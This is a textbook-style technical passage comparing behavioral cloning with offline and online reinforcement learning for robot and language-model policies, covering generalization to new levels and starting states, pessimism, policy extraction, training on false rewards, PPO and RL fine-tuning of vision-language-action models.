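The type of policy can also account for part of the gap between cloning and offline RL. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that cloning with diffusion policies, or with the faster but related consistency policies, performs about as well as many popular offline RL methods on the standard benchmark D4RL. On medium-quality data for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ordinary cloning scored 52.9, one step of policy improvement scored 59.6, and TD3+BC scored 59.3. Without using any rewards, cloning scored 65.3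 with a diffusion policy and 71.7 with a consistency policy. But MoReL, an offline RL method that also learns a model of the robot's dynamics, scored 95.4.

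## When reward-based offline learning does no better than cloning

In most comparisons between cloning and offline RL so far, the policy acted in the same environment that supplied its data. Much of offline RL's advantage can disappear when the environment changes. Offline RL can also fail because its value estimates are wrong, because it turns them into actions poorly, or because its settings are hard to tune without test runs. It sometimes succeeds for reasons other than the reward.

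### New levels in Procgen

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates every level from a number. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a million steps of each game on 200 levels, trained policies on the recordings, and tested the policies on other levels.

A level's layout stays fixed during an episode and affects what each action does, so we can count it as part of the state. An episode on an unseen level then starts in a state that no recording contains, and the ratio bound for familiar starts gives no guarantee. New levels also look different on screen, so a failure can come from the images or the layout, as in the robot tests.

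The demonstrator was a network that had learned each game by playing it. One data set came from the finished network. The other combined equal amounts of its play and that of an earlier version that scored half as much, and such data should favor offline RL. Yet cloning had a higher average score than BCQ, CQL and IQL on both data sets, on the training levels as well as on new ones. These are some of the average returns after training on the mixed data:

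| Game | Cloning, training levels | CQL, training levels | Cloning, new levels | CQL, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bossfight | 5.5 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Fruitbot | 22.0 | 26.1 | 18.8 | 24.5 |
| Starpilot | 21.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Miner | 9.5 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 0.4 |

The average covers games with very different results. On new levels, at least one of the three offline RL methods beat cloning in Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot, while cloning beat all three in the other 12. The split was the same with expert data.

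Mediratta and colleagues suspect that pessimism is to blame. An offline RL method learns to avoid actions it has not seen, so it may choose poorly in an unfamiliar state, while a clone does what worked in the most similar training state. But the offline RL methods seem to have struggled mainly with learning many levels at once. In the table, CQL was already 4.0 points behind cloning on the training levels in both Maze and Climber, and the gaps on new levels were smaller, at 2.8 and 3.7. Mediratta and colleagues also found that the drop from training levels to new levels was similar for all methods on average.

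Faulty implementations are an unlikely explanation, because offline RL matched or beat cloning in most games when trained and tested on a single level with mixed data.

More varied data helped every method. With the data set fixed at a million steps, increasing the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 clearly improved scores on new levels, while collecting ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. No method did well, even on the training levels, when the data came from the demonstrator's whole training history. In Abe and colleagues' experiments with walking robots, by contrast, IQL did better than cloning on data of that kind.

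In WebShop, a simulated online store, a program has to buy a product that fits a written description. A new description changes both the starting state and the reward. After training on human demonstrations, cloning had a higher average score on new descriptions than BCQ or CQL.

### Does pessimism hurt in new situations?

Lowering estimated values is harmless if it doesn't change which action looks best, so a small penalty that falls unevenly across actions can do more harm than a large one applied equally to all of them. Suppose the right action is worth 1.0 and the wrong one 0.8. Subtracting 10 from both leaves the right action ahead, but subtracting 0.3 from the right action alone puts it behind, at 0.7.

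In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) extend this idea to new environments. They consider tasks with a *symmetry*, meaning a change to the scene, such as a rotation, that leaves the value of every action the same. They prove that a very wide neural network can choose optimally in new environments however large the penalties are, provided that the penalties respect the symmetry and the best action stays far enough ahead of the others. They also construct cases in which much smaller penalties that break the symmetry produce a policy that is optimal in training but fails in new environments.

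Their test task is a simulated two-joint arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the center. They trained a network to reproduce pessimistic Q-values for four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested it at other positions. A perfect return is 1:

| Largest penalty | Penalties that respect the symmetry | Penalties that break it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
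| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

In practice, the penalties in offline RL depend on how well the data cover each action, and coverage is rarely symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL on data from one shoulder position and added a term that penalizes the policy for acting differently when the scene is rotated by 90 degrees. This raised the return at new positions from 0.49 to 0.98 with expert data and from 0.32 to 0.85 with suboptimal data. Adding rotated copies to the policy's training data instead gave a return of 0.61 with suboptimal data.

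These results weaken the explanation that pessimism in itself prevents offline RL from coping with new situations. They don't overturn the Procgen result, because the experiments compare versions of offline RL with each other. A clone trained with the same rotation term might gain just as much. The method also requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and it is hard to name one that connects two randomly generated mazes.

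Wang, Yang and colleagues offer another reply in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They propose pessimistic methods that learn from several environments and aim to perform well in new ones. But Weltevrede and colleagues point out that the agent in that analysis always starts in the same state, while an unobserved factor changes the rewards and the physics. The analysis therefore does not address new starting states.

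### When good values lead to poor actions

Most offline RL methods first learn values and then derive a policy from them, and either step can go wrong.

Errors in the values can build up. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the Q-value update corrects only the values of recorded actions. The values of other actions change only because the network generalizes. Suppose this makes the best action in the next state look 0.01 better than it is, at every update. With γ = 0.99, the total error E then settles where

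$$E=0.99\,(E+0.01),\qquad\text{so}\qquad E=0.99$$

That error is almost as large as the reward of 1 for success. If it were the same for every action, it would not change the policy, but in practice it makes only some actions look better than they should. IQL avoids this problem by using only recorded actions, but Mao and colleagues consider such methods too conservative when the data lack the best action, which is common when commands are continuous.

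In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) investigated why offline RL often does worse than imitation, although it should in principle cope with poorer data. They compared how performance changed with more data under different choices of method. Performance often depended less on the values themselves than on how the method turned them into a policy, a step called *policy extraction*, and on how well the policy handled new states during use.

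An example shows why extraction matters. In some state, an arm's recorded movements are 0, 1 and 2 centimeters to the right, equally often, but the best movement is 3 centimeters. Suppose the learned values are exactly right, with Q(a) = −(a − 3)². Ordinary cloning with squared error moves the arm 1 centimeter. IQL's weighted cloning, with weights proportional to exp(Q), moves it 1.95 centimeters, and no choice of weights can move it more than 2.

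TD3+BC can go further because it follows the slope of the value estimate. Its policy maximizes

$$-\lambda(\pi-3)^2-(\pi-1)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi=\frac{3\lambda+1}{\lambda+1}$$

With λ = 4, the arm moves 2.6 centimeters. The same values produce quite different policies depending on λ. Nobody recorded a movement beyond 2 centimeters, so the estimate there may be wrong. If the estimate kept rising past 3 centimeters, the arm would overshoot.

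Offline RL, like cloning, has trouble with new states during use. Park and colleagues suggest that the policy could keep training during use, guided by the value function. They argue that with this training and gradient-based extraction, as in TD3+BC, collecting broader data for the value function is the better way to improve offline RL. This is a strong defense of the approach, but it applies only when someone can collect new data.

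### Tuning that needs test runs

Cloning may also need test runs for tuning, but offline RL usually has more settings to tune. Mediratta and colleagues chose settings for every method by running the trained policies in the games, partly on 50 extra levels reserved for tuning. Because they tuned both cloning and offline RL this way, a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the Procgen result.

On a real robot, such tuning could take very long. The researchers list ranges that allow 16 combinations of settings for cloning and 384 for CQL. They trained three policies per combination and tested each for 200 episodes. Trying every combination this way would take 230,400 test episodes per game for CQL and 9,600 for cloning. At 30 seconds per episode, a robot arm would need 80 days for CQL and a little over three days for cloning. A sensible search would try far fewer combinations, but each would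 still need test runs.

The best counterargument for offline RL is that Kumar and colleagues greatly improved CQL by monitoring its Q-values during training, without any test runs. However, they designed this procedure for CQL, and other methods would need their own warning signs.

### Training on false rewards

The benefits of offline RL need not come from the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard data sets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained several offline RL methods on the results. These are the scores for ATAC, a method that trains its policy against a deliberately pessimistic value estimate. An expert scores about 100:

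| Data | Cloning | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, training history | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium quality | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium quality | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

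In the first row, ATAC did better with false rewards than with the true ones, and far better than cloning. Hopper's task is to move forward on one leg as fast as possible without falling, which the negated rewards penalize.

A pessimistic method learns to keep the Hopper robot upright even with false rewards because it assigns a low value to leaving the data. An episode ends when the robot falls, and for these tests the researchers removed the final step of each fall, so the fall itself was outside the data. The low value spreads back to the movements that lead to a fall, and the policy learns to avoid them. In this data, staying upright usually also means moving forward.

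A simplified calculation shows when this works. Suppose leaving the data has a value of −P, every step before that has a reward of −c, and γ = 0.99. A policy that leaves the data after T steps then has the value

$$-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^T P$$

| Steps before leaving the data | Zero rewards, P = 200 | −1 per step, P = 200 | −1 per step, P = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −180.9 | −190.4 | −54.8 |
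| 100 | −73.2 | −136.6 | −81.7 |
| 500 | −1.3 | −100.7 | −99.7 |

Even if every step is penalized, staying in the data for longer is better whenever P is larger than c/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a penalty of 1 per step. Staying is therefore always better with P = 200, but with P = 50 a policy with negated rewards does best by falling quickly. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay in the data a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method finds a policy that approximately maximizes the rewards it is given, false or not, among the policies that stay within the data. If all such policies are good at the real task, the false rewards do little harm.

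This condition fails in the other rows. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so their length doesn't indicate how good they are. Hopper's training history contains many ways of staying upright, some of them slow, and the policy can't learn which are better without the true rewards. The rewards therefore matter more when the data are more varied, which complicates the usual advice to collect data that are as varied as possible.

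Cloning learns each action separately, so it cannot use information about how episodes end. ATAC's gain over cloning in the first row therefore came from planning over many steps, without useful reward labels. But the data still contained a hint about the task, because someone had chosen to end the episode after a fall.

A similar hint was present in 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each data set contained 10 clean demonstrations and 100 noisy ones, and the tests used new goals. The researchers ended each recording at success and marked that ending. Averaging their results over the 15 tasks gives these success rates:

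| Method | True rewards | Zeros | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% |

Cloning, which uses no rewards, averaged 71%, so even with true rewards, offline RL had little or no overall advantage here. Results varied by task: ATAC was better at inserting a peg (82% against 58%), and cloning was better at closing a box (57% against 20%). Reversing the rewards reduced ATAC's average success by only about two points. Li and colleagues would not generally expect this robustness in the original version of Meta-World, where successful episodes continue to the full 500 steps.

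For each data set and each kind of false reward, the researchers tried up to four settings of ATAC and kept the one that scored best under the true rewards. Someone with only false rewards could not do this, so the results may overstate how well offline RL would work without correct rewards.

Some failures in these experiments had a second cause, because the researchers also removed the final step of each fall when they used false rewards. On medium-quality Walker2d data, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with all rewards set to zero, but it scored only 2.1 with true rewards when those final steps were removed. ATAC's score hardly changed in the same check, from 86.8 to 86.4.

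Li and colleagues recommend that tests of offline RL include a run with false rewards to show how much of a result depends on the reward. Kumar and colleagues' comparisons with cloning had no such control. Such a run would be especially useful for their grid with optimal data and new starting states, where pessimism may explain part of the gain.

The survival instinct can also preserve unwanted behavior. If every recording shows the rim grip, relabeling the data to penalize that grip will not stop a strongly pessimistic policy from using it.

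### Noisy rewards and faulty observations

Random errors in rewards are usually less harmful than consistent ones. Suppose a sensor reverses 20% of the success labels at random. An action with a true success rate of v then appears to succeed at a rate of

$$0.8v+0.2(1-v)=0.2+0.6v$$

The actions keep the same ranking, but the differences between them shrink to 60% of their true size. Telling two actions apart therefore takes roughly 2.8 times as many recordings (1/0.6²).

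A reward sensor that favors a bad action can make offline RL do worse than cloning. Suppose the sensor checks the gripper too early and counts every rim grip as a success, although the cup later slips. If the handle grip works 90% of the time, the recorded success rates are 100% for the rim and 90% for the handle. Offline RL then chooses the rim every time, while a clone still uses the handle as often as the demonstrators did. Offline RL also did worse than cloning in an experiment on HalfCheetah data with medium and expert recordings, where ATAC scored 41.0 with negated rewards and cloning scored 67.9.

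Correct rewards do not make up for faulty observations either. In the earlier example of an inaccurate camera, the clone learned to move 0.8 times as far as the camera indicated. If the reward falls with the square of the distance between gripper and cup, the same factor of 0.8 earns the highest expected reward with that camera. An offline RL policy would therefore make the same error as the clone after a change of camera. Some offline RL methods allow for corrupted data, but Li and colleagues note that most of them need an upper limit on the size of the corruption.

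### Asking a policy for a high return

The Decision Transformer is a middle ground between cloning and offline RL. It learns to predict each action from the recent steps and the return over the rest of the recorded episode. When used, it takes a high target return as input and predicts the actions that would go with it. Because it learns no Q-values, it avoids the errors that build up when Q-values are updated.

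The main theoretical weakness of outcome-conditioned policies is that they copy actions that succeeded by luck. In the earlier example of the gap and the bridge, a policy given success as its target will do no better than a clone of the successful episodes, because both will copy the lucky jumps.

The Decision Transformer performed best when the rewards were misleading. On the HalfCheetah data with medium and expert recordings, it scored 78.3 with negated rewards, almost the same as its 78.8 with true rewards. With negated rewards, cloning scored 67.9, and the four other offline RL methods that Li and colleagues tested scored between 37.9 and 42.4. The target return apparently had little effect on the Decision Transformer's behavior. With negated rewards, the target came from episodes that had gone badly, so a policy that followed it closely should have done much worse.

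Even where true rewards helped the Decision Transformer, they explain only part of its lead over cloning. On Hopper's training history, it scored 84.0 with true rewards and 60.7 with zeros in their place, while cloning scored 26.7. More than half of the lead remained without return information. Memory is a likely reason, since the Decision Transformer received the last 20 steps as input and the clone received only the current one. Memory also helped cloning in robomimic.

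After training on the mixed Procgen data, the Decision Transformer scored 5.5 on new Maze levels, ahead of cloning at 4.8 and the best offline RL method at 2.1. In Bossfight it scored only 0.6, against 5.1 for cloning and 7.9 for the best offline RL method. A transformer that cloned the actions without seeing returns did about as badly in Bossfight, at 0.4, so the type of network probably caused that failure. In Maze the same transformer scored 4.8, below the Decision Transformer's 5.5, which suggests that the target return helped there.

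## Learning from reward by acting in the environment

Offline methods learn only from recorded data. *RL fine-tuning* lets a cloned policy act in the environment, scores its attempts, and makes the actions from the better attempts more likely.

A policy that tends to drift to the left of the cup then gets practice from those positions, because its own mistakes take it there. It also picks its actions partly at random, so it sometimes tries things the demonstrators rarely did. Its score depends on the outcome, regardless of how closely the movement resembles a demonstration. Suppose again that every demonstrator grips the cup by the rim and the cup later slips. A policy that tries the handle 1% of the time will do so about ten times in 1,000 attempts. If those attempts succeed, training makes the handle grip more common.

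If the policy never tries the handle, the reward can't help. Nor can it help a policy that always fails, because every attempt gets the same score. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, let a policy make several attempts from the same start and discard the group if all of them end the same way. If the policy succeeds 4% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 28% chance of containing both a success and a failure. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 0.8%. For this reason, cloning usually comes first. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, skipped the initial cloning on a pick-and-place task, and the policy still had almost no success in simulation after several million steps.

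### One PPO update

Most of the experiments below use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the earlier example of a gripper beside the cup's handle, the cloned policy shifts the gripper right first with probability 0.75, and when it does, it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it closes the gripper immediately and succeeds 30% of the time.

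PPO starts by running the policy for a batch of attempts. It records every state, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave to each action. A second network, called the *critic*, learns to estimate the value of each state. If the policy succeeds from a state 75% of the time on average, a well-trained critic gives that state a value of 0.75.

PPO then subtracts the critic's estimate from each outcome, so a success counts as 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and a failure as 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. A single attempt can mislead, because closing immediately sometimes works. Over many attempts, however, each action's results average out to its true advantage, which is 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.75 = −0.45 for closing and 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = +0.15 for shifting.

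In a long task, luck in later steps makes this comparison noisy, so PPO usually also draws on the critic's estimates along the way:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\bigl[r_{t+l}+\gamma V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\bigr]$$

Each bracket measures how much better one step turned out than the critic predicted. With γ = λ = 1, the sum reduces to the return minus V(s_t), as in the example. A smaller λ gives less weight to later steps, which reduces the noise but makes the result depend more on the critic.

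Finally, PPO adjusts the policy. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, training maximizes the average over the batch of

$$\min\bigl(\rho\,\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\bigr)$$

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a failed attempt in which the gripper closed immediately lowers the probability of closing from 0.25 to 0.20, but no further. Small changes are safer because the batch came from the old policy, and a very different policy would reach other states. PPO then discards the batch, and the updated policy makes new attempts.

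A critic for a large VLA needs a lot of memory and can be hard to train. Tan and colleagues avoid using one by comparing each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts from the same start. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and one attempt in four succeeds, the success scores 1 − 0 = +1 and each failure scores 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33.

### Cloning and PPO on the same task

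In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on a simulated task in which an arm puts a named object on a plate. Both policies started from OpenVLA. In each training episode, the simulator chose one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, and placed the object and plate at random within a rectangle. The arm always started in the same pose. The RL policy received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate.

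Liu and colleagues used a motion-planning program to produce up to 64,000 demonstrations for cloning. Success leveled off at about 16,000, so they used the clone trained on that number. The RL policy cloned only 140 demonstrations before training with PPO. It overtook the clone on unseen objects and tables after about 400,000 steps, not many more than the roughly 315,000 steps in the clone's 16,000 demonstrations. By the end of training, it was 42.6% better on the same test. This is probably a relative figure, because in separate tests it led by 26 percentage points on unseen objects and 12.5 on unseen tables.

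| Test condition | Cloning | RL |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unseen tables | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Unseen objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New arm pose | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% |

Liu and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable under training conditions, but RL leads by 16 points there in these figures, so part of its lead elsewhere comes from being a better policy in general. In the 12 tests that changed the appearance of the scene, the objects and plates, or the instruction, each policy scored on average about 20 points lower than it did under training conditions. RL's drop was smaller than the clone's in some of these tests, such as unseen objects, and larger in others, such as unseen tables. In the last three rows of the table, RL dropped by an average of 16 points, compared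 with 38 for the clone.

The last three rows require the arm to move through unfamiliar positions. The planner's demonstrations followed similar paths, while the RL policy's attempts covered more of the workspace and more gripper orientations. A new starting pose may therefore resemble one the policy had already passed through mid-attempt. The RL policy also learned to retry failed grasps. When an object moved, the clone often continued as if nothing had happened, probably because the demonstrations contained no such events.

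Human demonstrations might have narrowed the gap, since people vary their movements and sometimes correct their own mistakes. The planner's recordings also contained so many idle steps that clones often got stuck, as in the earlier example of a pause before the first movement. Liu and colleagues removed about a third of the recorded actions to reduce this problem. They studied only simulated pick-and-place tasks.

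PPO also did better in this study than both GRPO, which compares attempts within a group instead of using a critic, and DPO, which learns offline from pairs of better and worse attempts. But Tan and colleagues got good results without a critic, so one isn't always necessary.

### A larger gap to familiar conditions

RL can raise success under changed conditions and still widen the gap to familiar ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 with PPO on tasks from three simulated benchmarks. They also tested their own variant, DRIVE. These are average success rates:

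| Policy and training | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, cloning | 36.6% | 29.2% | 7.4 points |
| π0, ordinary RL | 66.6% | 48.1% | 18.5 points |
| π0, DRIVE | 69.3% | 53.4% | 15.9 points |
| π0.5, cloning | 66.6% | 57.9% | 8.7 points |
| π0.5, ordinary RL | 85.9% | 71.1% | 14.8 points |
| π0.5, DRIVE | 88.2% | 73.1% | 15.1 points |

For π0, ordinary RL added 30 points under familiar conditions and 19 under changed ones. Much of what the policy learned carried over, but some of it worked only under the conditions it had practiced in. If a clone often fails even in familiar scenes, its success rate has less room to fall when the scene changes, so a small gap between familiar and changed conditions does not necessarily mean the clone is robust.

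The size of the gap depends on the tests. Liu and colleagues saw it shrink slightly with OpenVLA, but in tests modeled on theirs, it grew from 21 to 33 points for π0.5. On two tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, π0.5 scored about 93% after RL under both familiar and changed conditions. Each result comes from a single training run, so DRIVE's 2-point advantage over ordinary RL on π0.5 could be due to chance, though the large gains from RL are unlikely to be.

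DRIVE rewards variety among successful attempts. The policy makes eight attempts from each start, and a program measures how much each one differs from the others. Successful attempts get a bonus that grows with this difference, while failures get none. Giving every success the same bonus or shuffling the bonuses among the successes worked less well. On a real two-armed robot, DRIVE succeeded in 75% of trials with added objects, new backgrounds or new lighting, compared with 64% for ordinary RL. None of these trials changed the robot's starting pose.

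Li and colleagues also examined what RL had changed in π0 by repeating attempts from 32 fixed starting states. To succeed 64 times from one state, the clone needed 258 attempts on average and the RL policy needed 123. As the number of attempts grew, the clone's chance of succeeding at least once got closer to the RL policy's. So in these tasks, RL seems largely to have increased the frequency of successful behavior that the clone could already produce occasionally.

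### Which starts the policy practices from

RL fine-tuning maximizes the average return over the starts used in training:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s p_0(s)\,V^\pi(s)$$

A starting state with probability zero has no direct effect on this sum. The policy may still handle it well, because it passed through similar states during practice or because its network generalizes. But a high reward doesn't guarantee this, just as a perfect fit to the demonstrations doesn't guarantee that a cloned policy will handle new starting states.

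Tan and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT with RL, which reduced its failure rate on the standard LIBERO tasks from 3.3% to 2.5%. When Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting pose, the RL-trained policy, RIPT-VLA, succeeded 36.7% of the time, about the same as the 37.2% for the cloned OpenVLA-OFT. With new camera viewpoints, RIPT-VLA scored 58.3% and the clone 59.7%. Tan and colleagues describe their policies as robust to the initial state, but that robustness did not extend to the changed starting poses.

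Tan and colleagues' method typically takes its starting states for practice from the demonstrations, so RL adds no new ones. Liu and colleagues didn't vary the arm's pose during training either, yet their RL policy coped well with new poses. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenVLA-OFT, the policy Tan and colleagues trained, had less left to learn. It already succeeded in about 97% of episodes, so all eight attempts in a group would succeed about 76% of the time, and Tan and colleagues' method discards such groups. Liu and colleagues' policy started out much weaker and practiced with objects in constantly changing places. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

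Shi and colleagues got results closer to those of Liu and colleagues. They trained π0.5 with the arm starting in one fixed pose, then moved the real arm's gripper by 5 centimeters and rotated it by 30 degrees before each test. With these changes, the policy trained with RL in simulation succeeded more often than two behavioral clones, and its success rate dropped the least.

Li and colleagues varied object positions during RL on LIBERO-Plus but changed arm poses only in testing. On RoboTwin, they included some changed arm poses in training and tested on others. But they report a single average over all the changed conditions, so their results don't show whether practicing with varied poses helped with new poses.

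Starting states are often easier to vary in RL than in cloning. If only 5% of demonstrations cover the right-hand side of the table, better coverage requires more demonstrations there. With RL, the designers can start half of the practice episodes on the right without a demonstrator, though they need a way to set up those starts and judge success, and a policy that sometimes succeeds from them.

A policy can even practice from the exact scene where it will work. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT inside a *world model*, a network that generates the camera images likely to follow from the robot's actions. The practice needs only one starting image and an instruction. GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, judged whether each simulated attempt succeeded. After the policy practiced from images of the test scenes, its success rate at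 closing a real drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at the other tasks.

### RL for real robots

Practice on a real robot is slow, and PPO discards the data it collects after every update. PPO also needs the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for policies that generate movements by flow matching. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with RECAP, a method that repeats a form of offline RL on a growing set of recordings.

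The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. They can also take over to correct a mistake. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and a program uses its predictions to label actions as better or worse than expected. The policy then trains on all the recordings by supervised learning, with this label as an extra input. In use, the policy always receives the label "better". In the gripper example, the program would mostly label closing immediately "worse" and shifting right "better", so the policy would learn to shift right when given the label "better".

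On some of the hardest tasks, training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, both without interruption. The value network predicts the number of steps to success, so the training favors speed, while a clone copies the pace of slow demonstrators. But RECAP combines rewards, the robot's own attempts and human corrections, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

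Shi and colleagues moved the practice into a simulator instead. Their policies first cloned 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones. During RL in simulation, the training objective kept a cloning term for the real demonstrations, with weight β:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,L_{\text{cloning}}$$

Adding RL to cloning raised average success on four real tasks from 45.9% to 66.1% for π0.5 and from 40.0% to 64.0% for OpenVLA. The real demonstrations were essential, since π0.5 scored 81.3% on the pick-and-place task with the full method but only 6.3% when trained only in simulation. Reward from a simulator can teach a policy to recover from its mistakes, but the policy still has to work with real images and physics.

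### Is it the reward or the practice?

RL fine-tuning changes both the states in a policy's training data and the way training selects actions. DAgger, which asks an expert for the right action in states the learner reaches, changes only the states:

| Training | States come from | Actions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Demonstrators | Demonstrators |
| DAgger | The learner | An expert |
| Cloning the learner's successes | The learner | Attempts that succeeded |
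| RL fine-tuning | The learner | All attempts, weighted by outcome |

DAgger's success in Super Tux Kart shows that a policy can learn to recover from its own mistakes without any reward. DAgger also gets more information than RL from each attempt. Over 100 steps, it can collect 100 correct actions, while RL may only get a signal that the attempt succeeded or failed. But DAgger also learns the expert's errors. In the earlier example, if the expert closes the gripper too early a quarter of the time and labels states the same way, DAgger's policy succeeds 75% of the time, while RL can reach 90%.

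Sharma and colleagues compared RL with cloning the policy's own successes. The original policy made as many steps in the world model as the RL policy did in training. They kept the successful attempts and trained the policy again on equal parts of these and the original demonstrations. These are success rates on a real robot:

| Task | Original clone | With its own successes | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
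| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the sink | 4% | 10% | 72% |
| Eggplant into the basket | 8% | 17% | 78% |

Both methods used the policy's own attempts and the same kind of success label, so neither of these alone can explain the large differences in the last two rows. RL also learned from failures, and it collected new attempts as the policy improved, while the other method kept using attempts by the original policy. The comparison does not show whether learning from failures or collecting new attempts mattered more.

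Shi and colleagues tested whether a clone can match RL if it learns from a good RL policy's recorded steps. On the drawer-opening task, they replaced the clone's usual simulated demonstrations with about 160,000 steps from such a policy. This raised its success rate from 10% to 20%, while direct RL reached 65%, or 13 of 20 attempts. On the pick-and-place task, the clone succeeded 75.0% of the time and RL 81.3%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few trials.

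A skilled RL policy makes few mistakes, so its recordings may contain as few recoveries as a human expert's. DAgger could test whether this is why the clone does worse than direct RL. The RL policy would label the states that the clone visits, and the clone would train on those labels. If the clone then did as well as direct RL, direct RL's advantage would come from practice in the states the policy itself visits, and the reward would have been necessary only to train the expert. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues ran this test.

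### Language models

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and each generated word is an action. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers is a form of behavioral cloning, and a new kind of prompt is a changed starting state. Liu and colleagues cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that RL copes better than SFT with such changes. One of the paper's tasks was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt stated the rule each time. RL improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse. The model still needed SFT first, to learn to answer in a form that a program could score.

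*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of this failure to training prompts that never varied. If every prompt gives the same rule, a model can fit the examples without using it, just as a robot can learn to reach for a fixed spot if the cup never moves. Varying the prompts removed this shortcut. When the example answers also included worked reasoning, SFT matched or exceeded RL in the paper's tests.

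*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems on the first try, but that their base models solved more when allowed many tries. As with π0, RL had mainly made existing successes more frequent.
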